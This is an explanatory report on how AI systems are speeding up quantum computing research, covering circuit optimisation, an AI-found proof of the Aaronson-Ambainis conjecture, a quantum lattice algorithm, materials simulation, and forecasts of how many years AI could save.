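AlphaTensor-Quantum, a Google DeepMind system that Ruiz and colleagues described in 2025, is designed to reduce the number of T gates in a circuit. T gates, like Toffoli gates, use up magic states. The system represents the relevant part of the circuit as a three-dimensional table of 0s and 1s, then plays a game in which each move removes a simple pattern from the table and stands for one T gate. Clearing the table in fewer moves gives a circuit with fewer T gates, and the system uses reinforcement learning to learn which moves work.

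For multiplication in finite fields, a kind of arithmetic common in cryptography, AlphaTensor-Quantum found a method similar to the one Karatsuba discovered in 1960, which multiplies two eight-digit numbers with 27 single-digit products instead of 64. For important parts of Shor's algorithm and of chemistry simulations, AlphaTensor-Quantum matched the best human designs. Ruiz and colleagues said it could save hundreds of hours of research, so in those cases the benefit is less work for researchers, not a smaller quantum computer.

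AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, searches for programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needed. Google's researchers also used it to optimise circuits that simulated two organic molecules on the Willow chip.

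*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar search to the whole factoring circuit. Gidney's circuit does arithmetic with about 20,000 small primes and performs a table lookup for each one in turn. The new circuit shares each lookup among up to 24 primes, which produced the largest saving. Sharma and Lau (2026) independently worked on the same idea, with up to eight primes per lookup. Each circuit listed in the table is the one with the lowest product of qubit count and gate count.

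| Circuit for RSA-2048 | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates | Product (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney, 2025 | 1,691 | 4.71 billion | 7.96 |
| Sharma and Lau, 2026 | 1,806 | 2.55 billion | 4.60 |
| Li and colleagues, 2026 | 2,433 | 0.98 billion | 2.38 |

The product fell by 70% compared with Gidney's circuit entirely because the new circuit uses fewer gates. It needs 44% more logical qubits. Li and colleagues also searched for the circuit with the fewest logical qubits, but reduced the number only from 1,323 to 1,306. Their search would therefore do much more to shorten the calculation on a large machine than to let a small machine run it. The independent result by Sharma and Lau suggests that other researchers would soon have found part of the saving anyway.

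AI agents have also made circuits for simulating matter more efficient. In *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026), agents competed to improve solutions to three problems, and an automatic test checked every entry. The first problem was to represent electrons on a lattice of 225 sites with qubits. The agents' description needed 37% fewer qubit operations than the textbook method's and was 23% better than that of a leading conventional optimiser. They also found a layout for 64 qubits that needed 73% fewer swaps between neighbours than the standard arrangement. In small circuits of eight qubits, they removed up to 66% of the CNOT gates, which flip one qubit if another is 1. These improvements apply to single steps, so a whole calculation would gain less. The 23% improvement over the conventional optimiser is more informative than the comparisons with standard methods,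 which are easier to beat.

### Searching for codes

AI can also look for error-correcting codes. In 2024 Olle and colleagues trained a reinforcement-learning program that takes as input the number of qubits, the available operations and the type of noise. It builds a circuit one operation at a time and is rewarded for the errors the resulting code can detect. The program found codes with up to 25 physical qubits and a code distance of up to 5, along with the circuits that prepare them.

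The surface code also uses 25 data qubits at this distance, so these small codes were useful mainly as a test of the method. Larger searches are difficult because the number of possible codes grows exponentially, and calculating the distance of even one code can take a very long time. Researchers therefore usually start from a family of codes they know to be good.

Cain and colleagues did this for their atomic computer. Their largest code stores 1,480 logical qubits in 5,278 data qubits, or about 3.6 data qubits per logical qubit. A surface code of distance 24, which gives similar protection, needs 24² = 576 per logical qubit. This 161-fold reduction is much larger than any from circuit optimisation, but the team has not said whether AI helped find the code. The code's error rate is an extrapolation, because at the physical error rate they assume, the whole block should fail about once in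 100 billion cycles, which is too rare to observe in a simulation.

### A proof about what quantum computers can't do

In November 2026 AI settled the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a question from 2008 about the limits of quantum computing. The conjecture is about how often a computer has to read its data. Physical Superintelligence's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the start-up's research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of a run.

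*AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (Swayne, 2026) compares the data to a row of closed boxes that each contain a 0 or a 1. An ordinary computer opens one box at a time, while a quantum computer can interact with many at once, though it doesn't learn everything inside them. If the contents follow a repeating pattern, as in Shor's algorithm, a quantum computer can find the pattern with exponentially fewer reads. Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis asked whether it could also need exponentially fewer reads when the contents are random and the question has a yes-or-no answer.

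The proof shows that it can't, at least for most random contents. After T reads, the probability that a quantum computer answers yes is a polynomial in the contents of the boxes, with a degree of at most 2T. With four boxes it might be

f = 0.1 + 0.5x₄ + 0.2x₁x₂ + 0.1x₃

where each x is the 0 or 1 in that box. Here box 4 has the most influence, because its content changes the probability by 0.5. The theorem guarantees that if the probability varies noticeably, at least one box has a noticeable influence, however many boxes there are. An ordinary computer can therefore open the most influential box, put its content into the polynomial, and repeat until the remaining boxes hardly matter. It then knows roughly how likely the quantum computer is to say yes.

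If a quantum computer needs T reads, the number an ordinary computer needs grows at most as a fixed power of T. If that power were 3, an ordinary computer would need about a million reads to match 100 quantum ones. With an exponential gap, it might have needed 2¹⁰⁰ reads.

Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says the theorem rules out a kind of speedup that most experts already did not believe in. The theorem doesn't affect Shor's algorithm or the simulation of physics and chemistry, and it limits only the number of reads, so a quantum computer could still save time processing the data. Its practical benefit is to give researchers a better reason to look for problems with structure.

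AI brought the proof forward by less than the 18 years the conjecture had been open. The proof uses ideas from several mathematicians, and a group mostly at Stanford had already proved a special case in August 2026. Aaronson thinks people would very likely have found the full proof with some more years of work. The same group then explained the AI's proof in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with some help from Anthropic's public models.

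### A faster attack on structured lattices

On 30 November Anthropic published a result that extends the advantage of quantum computers. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers base new encryption systems on such problems because quantum computers seemed unable to solve them quickly.

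One such problem is to find the unknown numbers in a list of equations that are all slightly wrong. If the equations were exact, school algebra would be enough. With a small random error in each, no fast method is known when there are hundreds of unknowns. Practical systems use structured lattices, in which shifting the coefficients of one equation produces many others. This makes the keys smaller, but it also gives attackers a pattern to exploit. The new algorithm uses this pattern, which the best practical attacks so far have essentially ignored, as Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*.

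Anthropic had shown the work to several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) two weeks earlier. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as approximately

n^(poly(k) × log n)

where n is the size of each structured component, k is the number of components and poly(k) is a polynomial in k. For fixed k this is quasi-polynomial, which means that it grows faster than any fixed power of n but much more slowly than an exponential. If poly(k) were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, n = 1,024 would give 1,024¹⁰ = 2¹⁰⁰ steps, compared with 2¹⁰²⁴ for an exponential algorithm.

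The algorithm does not break the current US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. They keep n at 256 and increase k for more security, which makes the algorithm much slower. CIRG estimates that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the algorithm to break the weakest versions. Older attacks would take much less computing, but even they are far beyond practical reach.

Experts disagree about how worried to be. Before the paper came out, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* that encryption based on these problems was not really safe from quantum computers. After reading it, he added that the effect might depend strongly on whether anyone can reduce the resources a larger k requires, according to Tsai (2026) in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make practical systems easier to break. It still recommends moving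 to the new standards, because a much smaller quantum computer could break the encryption they replace.

The lattice algorithm is consistent with the Aaronson–Ambainis theorem, which limits how many reads a quantum computer can save on random data. The algorithm's advantage comes from the structure of a particular kind of problem and is measured in total steps rather than reads. Aaronson expected the algorithm to be a significant advance for quantum algorithms in general, but its usefulness outside cryptography is still unknown.

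### Why theory moves fastest

These results could be checked without building a machine. The proof checker Lean accepted the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, and the researchers then used their system on related problems. Other areas of theoretical computer science moved just as fast. *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof in November that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which settles a question from the late 1960s. The number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices therefore grows roughly as n^2.25.

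Many circuits are also easy to check. An ordinary computer can't simulate a large quantum circuit in general, but it can often use algebra to confirm that a shorter circuit is equivalent to a longer one. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* gives this as a reason agents suit circuit optimization. In *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), agents formalised the quantum attacks on RSA-2048 and on elliptic curves.

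Random tests are less reliable, as the factoring circuit by Li and colleagues shows. To save qubits, it uses registers that overflow about once in ten billion cases. Ordinary testing would almost certainly miss such an error, so the team calculated an upper limit on its probability instead.

A proof checker can't confirm the physical assumptions behind an estimate. It could verify that a circuit has a billion Toffoli gates, but engineers have to find out whether a cat qubit can go 100 years without a certain error. Better theory reduces the size of the machine they have to build, but it doesn't make any single chip quicker to fabricate. A tenfold reduction in the qubits required would spare engineers a little over three doublings in machine size, since 2^3.3 ≈ 10.

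### Simulating materials with AI or a quantum computer

Simulating materials is one of the main expected uses of quantum computers, because the electrons in a material also obey quantum mechanics. But AI on ordinary computers is getting better at these simulations, and researchers can use it now. Whether this reduces the need for quantum computers depends on how many important materials are too difficult to simulate on ordinary computers.

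Density functional theory (DFT) is accurate enough for many materials, and learned force fields can come close to its accuracy with a small fraction of the computation. Neural networks aren't limited to reproducing DFT results. In 2017 Carleo and Troyer used one to represent the quantum state of many interacting magnetic particles. The network takes an arrangement of the particles as input and returns its amplitude, so the computer doesn't need to store all 2ⁿ amplitudes for n particles. Training adjusts the network to minimize the energy and needs no data from DFT.

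Lee and colleagues made a more general argument in 2023, in *Evaluating the evidence for exponential quantum advantage in ground-state quantum chemistry*. To calculate a molecule's lowest energy, a quantum computer needs a starting state that resembles the true one. If the two overlap by 50%, about half of the runs find the right energy, but if they overlap by a billionth, only about one run in a billion does. Researchers usually find the starting state with an ordinary computer, but an ordinary computer that can get close to the true state can often calculate the energy well too. Lee and colleagues found no evidence so far of an exponential quantum advantage across chemistry as a whole, although they think smaller speedups could still be useful.

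The case for quantum computers rests on problems that classical methods, including AI, handle poorly. DFT and the force fields trained on it are unreliable when electrons interact strongly, as in copper-based superconductors and some catalysts. A neural network that represents the quantum state directly avoids this problem, but it may settle on the wrong state with no indication of how large the error is. An error-corrected quantum computer has an advantage in simulating how electrons move over time, for example after light hits a solar cell. The computation it needs grows roughly in proportion to the simulated time, while the computation needed for exact methods on ordinary computers can grow exponentially.

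Each approach can also improve the other. A quantum computer could calculate a few hundred difficult cases accurately, and researchers could use the results to train a model that screens millions of crystals. AI can reduce the resources the quantum calculation needs, as the agents did when they found a better way to represent electrons with qubits.

AI probably reduces the number of materials problems that need a quantum computer, but not to zero. The effect should be greatest for early quantum computers, because the small problems they can handle are often ones that ordinary methods already solve well. Larger machines could still be valuable for materials on which ordinary methods disagree or fail.

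Even exact energies would correct only some of the errors in materials discovery. With them, Di Gianluca and colleagues might have identified in advance some of the compounds that separated into several substances. But a quantum computer that only calculated the energy of the ordered crystal would not have predicted the disordered crystals.

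## Forecasting how many years AI could save

A simple way to forecast how much time AI could save is to divide the length of each stage by its speedup from AI, then add up the results. The first two examples below use invented stage lengths and speedups to show which assumptions matter most.

### A material that takes 15 years

Suppose it takes 3 years to discover a material, 4 to develop it in the laboratory, and 8 to scale up production and get it into use.

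| Stage | Without AI | Speedup | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 3 years | 10 | 0.3 years | 2.7 years |
| Laboratory development | 4 years | 2 | 2.0 years | 2.0 years |
| Scale-up | 8 years | 1.1 | 7.3 years | 0.7 years |
| Whole path | 15 years | 1.6 | 9.6 years | 5.4 years |

Discovery accounts for half of the saving, but making it instant would save only another 0.3 years. If AI made discovery instant and changed nothing else, the whole path would take 12 years instead of 15. Scale-up accounts for three-quarters of the time the path takes with AI, so raising its speedup from 1.1 times to 1.5 times would save another 1.9 years.

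The result also depends on how long each stage originally took. Design was only a small part of the nine years it took to develop QuesTek's M54 steel, so the same three speedups would have cut the total to a little over six years, an overall speedup of only 1.4 times.

### A quantum computer that takes 12 years

Suppose a useful quantum computer requires 2 years of theory to find better algorithms and codes, 2 years of work on control and decoding software, and 8 years of hardware development. The hardware goes through four generations of chips, and each takes 2 years to design, fabricate and test. If AI makes theory 5 times as fast, software 4 times and hardware 1.2 times, the total falls from 12 years to 7.6.

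| Change to one assumption | Total with AI |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 years |
| Theory 10 times as fast instead of 5 | 7.4 years |
| Software 8 times as fast instead of 4 | 7.3 years |
| Hardware 1.5 times as fast instead of 1.2 | 6.2 years |
| Three generations of chips instead of four | 5.9 years |

The number of chip generations matters more than any of these speedups. If each generation doubles the number of qubits, an error-correcting code or algorithm that needs half as many qubits makes one generation unnecessary and saves 1.7 years. That is slightly more than AI saves by making theoretical research five times as fast.

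The example also assumes that each stage starts when the previous one ends. In practice, theorists and programmers work while engineers are making chips. If all three stages start together, the total is just the hardware time, which is 8 years without AI and 6.7 with it. AI then saves 1.3 years instead of 4.4, a bigger difference than any in the table.

### What these sums leave out

Both examples follow a single project, but a field runs many at once. Companies start about ten projects for every new material they bring into use. If each has a 10% chance of success, ten projects have a 65% chance of producing at least one new material. If AI lets companies run 30 projects, the chance rises to 96%. No project finishes sooner, but the field is less likely to have to start again. More projects need more pilot plants and staff, so it may be cheaper to choose projects that are more likely to succeed.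 Ten projects with a 20% chance each would have an 89% chance of at least one success.

AI could also speed up the bottleneck, scale-up, by more than the example assumes. The example uses a speedup of 1.1 throughout, but AI-designed sensors, furnaces and robots might become available partway through. If, from year five on, they made scale-up twice as fast as it was without AI, the material would be ready after 7.5 years instead of 9.6. However, engineers would first have to build and test this equipment, and some ageing tests would still take years.

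### Ideas that get harder to find

A speedup may also fade, because researchers use up the easier ideas. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that across various industries, products and firms, research effort is rising substantially while research productivity is falling sharply. For example, doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

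An 18-fold increase over about four decades means that the effort needed doubled roughly every ten years, while chip density doubled about every two. These figures fit a simple model in which the growth rate of density is proportional to research effort divided by density to the power of 0.2. Suppose AI suddenly made all chip researchers ten times as productive, the number of researchers kept growing as before, and there were no physical limits. Density would at first grow ten times as fast, but the speedup would fall to five-fold in less than two years and to two-fold in eight or nine. In the long run, the industry would be about 33 years ahead of its old schedule but progressing at its old pace.

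Cotra similarly argues that in AI research, the uplift from AI has to keep rising just to maintain the new pace, because the human workforce grows at about the same rate as before.

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions why the measure that Bloom and colleagues use should be the benchmark. The measure treats each doubling as the same amount of progress, although doubling a billion transistors on a chip adds far more of them than doubling 2,000. *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* accepts the trend but argues that it isn't enough by itself to stop progress. Progress can continue if research effort grows fast enough, and AI can increase some kinds of effort much faster than universities can train scientists.

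### Decades of science in a few years

The best-known forecast is from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in October 2024 that AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in 5 to 10, a ten-fold acceleration. The period starts once "powerful AI" exists. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can run as millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. It would analyse data, design experiments and direct laboratory robots or people to carry them out.

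Amodei argues that a few discoveries, about one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. He thinks a lack of talent limits these discoveries more than experiments do, because the same few people often make several of them, and many could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Many such discoveries also don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them in parallel.

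Amodei lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve:

- the speed of the outside world
- missing data
- systems that are too complex or chaotic to predict
- constraints from people, such as laws and habits
- the laws of physics

Under the first limit, he mentions hardware and materials science and notes that experiments often have to be done in sequence. His tenfold forecast is for biology, so it does not directly support a similar forecast for batteries or quantum chips. He expects AI to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by building better tools for collecting data.

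Amodei has since predicted when powerful AI will arrive. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his earlier definition. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that he expected such AI within a year or two, though he said continued exponential progress was not certain. In a February interview with Patel (2026), *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he predicted it in one to three years and thought it nearly certain by 2035. If it arrives between 2027 and 2029, his forecast for biology would come true between 2032 and 2039.

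Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, uses a CES model to test what such AI could do. His main example has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, based on an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. That study compared teams of people, so the value may be different for machines. With this elasticity, if AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share a of research spending, progress speeds up by a factor of

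1/(1 − a)²

If AI automates a fraction a of research work, the speedup is greater than the 1/(1 − a) given by Amdahl's law, because a laboratory can spend the money it saves on the remaining tasks. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Share of spending (a) | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Half of non-labour tasks | 1/6 | 1.44 |
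| All non-labour tasks | 1/3 | 2.25 |
| All non-labour tasks and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 |
| All non-labour tasks and 90% of human tasks | 14/15 | 225 |

A ten-fold acceleration requires a share of about 68%, or all non-labour tasks and just over half of human ones. Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how good it is at each. The last row is too optimistic for laboratory science, because it assumes furnaces and microscopes become infinitely productive too. If AI did 90% of human tasks but improved only half of the non-labour ones, the acceleration would be 18-fold instead of 225-fold. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics and software design than in drug development or particle physics.

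Others think Amodei is too cautious. In the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, one commenter doubts that anyone can confidently rule out ways to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks Amodei lists. Jones's model can't settle this, because it takes the strength of the bottlenecks as given.

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in just a few years. They give thinking a weight of 0.7, so a ten-fold acceleration would require 27 times as much thinking (10^(1/0.7)) if nothing else changed. Millions of AI copies might well supply that. But if thinking had a weight of only 0.3, as it might in fields with expensive experiments, the same acceleration would require more than 2,000 times as much. In Jones's model, no amount of thinking would produce a ten-fold acceleration if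 AI could do only a third of the work. The disagreement is therefore largely about how well more thinking can replace physical experiments.

Recent forecasts of how much AI would speed up AI research have been too low. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (spring 2026), Todd notes that Epoch AI had dated an earlier increase in the pace of AI progress to early 2024. Todd estimated at the time that a 1.6-fold uplift for researchers would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, but by November METR's estimate for Anthropic was about two times. Todd has since extrapolated Anthropic's data and expects Claude to lead the company's internal research by mid-2027. These errors are a reason to take forecasts of fast progress in software seriously, but they are weak evidence about fields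 where experiments take months.

### More papers but not more progress

In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI could even slow science down. The number of scientific papers has grown exponentially, but several studies indicate that breakthroughs have not kept pace, which they call the production-progress paradox. They blame this partly on universities and funders that reward researchers for publishing more. AI makes papers easier to produce, so it could widen the gap. It also lets researchers use methods they don't fully understand, and Narayanan and Kapoor have identified more than 600 papers affected by errors in the use of machine learning.

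Some evidence supports their concern. Programmable Mutter's *AI is great for scientists. Perhaps it's not so great for science* describes a study by Evans and co-authors, who found that scientists who use AI publish more, are cited more and get promoted sooner. But research that uses AI tends to concentrate on a smaller set of popular questions. These are correlations, so AI may not be the cause. Popular questions may have more data, which makes AI easier to use on them.

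In materials science, GNoME's long list of predicted crystals is an example of output getting ahead of progress.

There are two main replies to Narayanan and Kapoor. First, much of R&D does not depend on publishing. A battery company that misjudges a material will find out when the cells fail, and a proof checker rejects a wrong proof however well somebody presents it. Second, Bloom and colleagues explain the paradox differently. If breakthroughs are rarer because ideas have become harder to find, more research would still help, although each addition would help less. If bad incentives are the cause, more papers could do harm by taking up reviewers' time and hiding good work. Both explanations could be true, and the balance probably varies between fields.

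In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman makes a more limited objection to forecasts like Amodei's. He cites the productivity paradox, in which new technology spreads widely long before it improves measured productivity. A similar lag would delay the benefits of AI but not rule them out.

### Dates for a fault-tolerant quantum computer

There are many quantum computing forecasts with specific dates, most of them for a fault-tolerant machine, which corrects errors well enough to run long calculations reliably. If AI were already saving years, some of these dates should have moved earlier.

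IBM has not changed the 2029 delivery date it announced in 2025 for Starling, its first fault-tolerant system. IBM (2026) repeated that date in October and said that work was on course, but it did not credit AI.

In June 2026 Microsoft presented a new chip, Majorana 2, and said it now expected a scalable quantum computer by 2029, "cutting its original timeline in half". It gave some of the credit to AI agents. But according to Euronext, Microsoft had previously said only "years, not decades", without naming a target year. Halving the remaining time implies an original date of about 2032, counting from the June announcement, or 2033, counting from the first Majorana chip in February 2025. Microsoft also released its Discovery platform for AI-assisted research to all customers in the same announcement, so it had a commercial reason to credit AI. Microsoft's *The Majorana 2 quantum processor*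 bases the new date on progress in manufacturing the qubits, and agents may have contributed to that progress.

Other organisations have also set early dates:

- The US Department of Energy wants a fault-tolerant computer for science by 2028, according to The News International's *US plans to build world's first fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2026).
- The cloud company AWS and the quantum company QuEra have a roadmap to fault tolerance within two years of June 2026, as reported by Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and QuEra lay out roadmap to fault-tolerant quantum computing*.
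- Quantinuum is aiming for 2029 with its Apollo machine, according to Disrupts' *Quantinuum maps fault-tolerant quantum path to Apollo by 2029*.

More money could explain some of this optimism, since IBM alone plans to spend $10 billion on quantum machines.

Companies' past records are hard to judge. Quantum Brief's *Quantum roadmap tracker* lists 50 milestones, of which companies have delivered 27, missed the date for two, and have 21 still to come. Companies announced some of the 27 only after achieving them, such as Google's error correction on Willow, so the 93% delivered (27 of 29) is not the share of forecasts that came true. Google has set no date for its planned machine with a million physical qubits.

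DARPA, a US defence research agency, runs the most thorough outside review. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative, launched in 2024, assesses whether anyone can build a quantum computer by 2033 whose computational value exceeds its cost. DARPA now considers it more likely than not that at least one company will. It reasons that different companies face different obstacles, so one company's failure does not imply that the others will fail. DARPA does not mention AI. As of October 2026, six companies, including IBM and Microsoft, had reached the final stage, in which independent experts test their hardware.

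Expert surveys cover a harder task, breaking RSA-2048 encryption within 24 hours. Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* surveyed 26 experts, who put the chance at 28% to 49% within ten years and 51% to 70% within 15. Each range runs from a pessimistic to an optimistic reading of their answers. The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023* gave an average of 11% within five years and 31% within ten.

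The higher ten-year figure shows almost no change in the expected date, because the ten years now end in 2035 instead of 2033. If the yearly risk implied by the 2023 answers for 2028 to 2033 had continued for two more years, the chance by 2035 would have been about 38%, and the middle of the new range is about 39%. But the pessimistic 15-year figure rose from 33% to 51%, which is probably too much for a two-year shift to explain, so some experts do seem to expect the machine sooner.

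Their answers may already be out of date. PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026) dates the report to 9 March 2026, before most of the year's new designs for code-breaking machines. Shaw says in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface* that advances in algorithms and architectures have made elliptic-curve encryption vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048. AAP's *Project Eleven Publishes Quantum Report with Q-Day Baseline Scenario in 2033* gives a similar forecast from a company that works on protecting blockchains from quantum computers.

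AI may have contributed to these earlier dates by helping with theory, as it did with the algorithm by Cain and colleagues. But the machine will arrive later if the untested hardware in the new designs takes longer to develop than the generations of chips it replaces.
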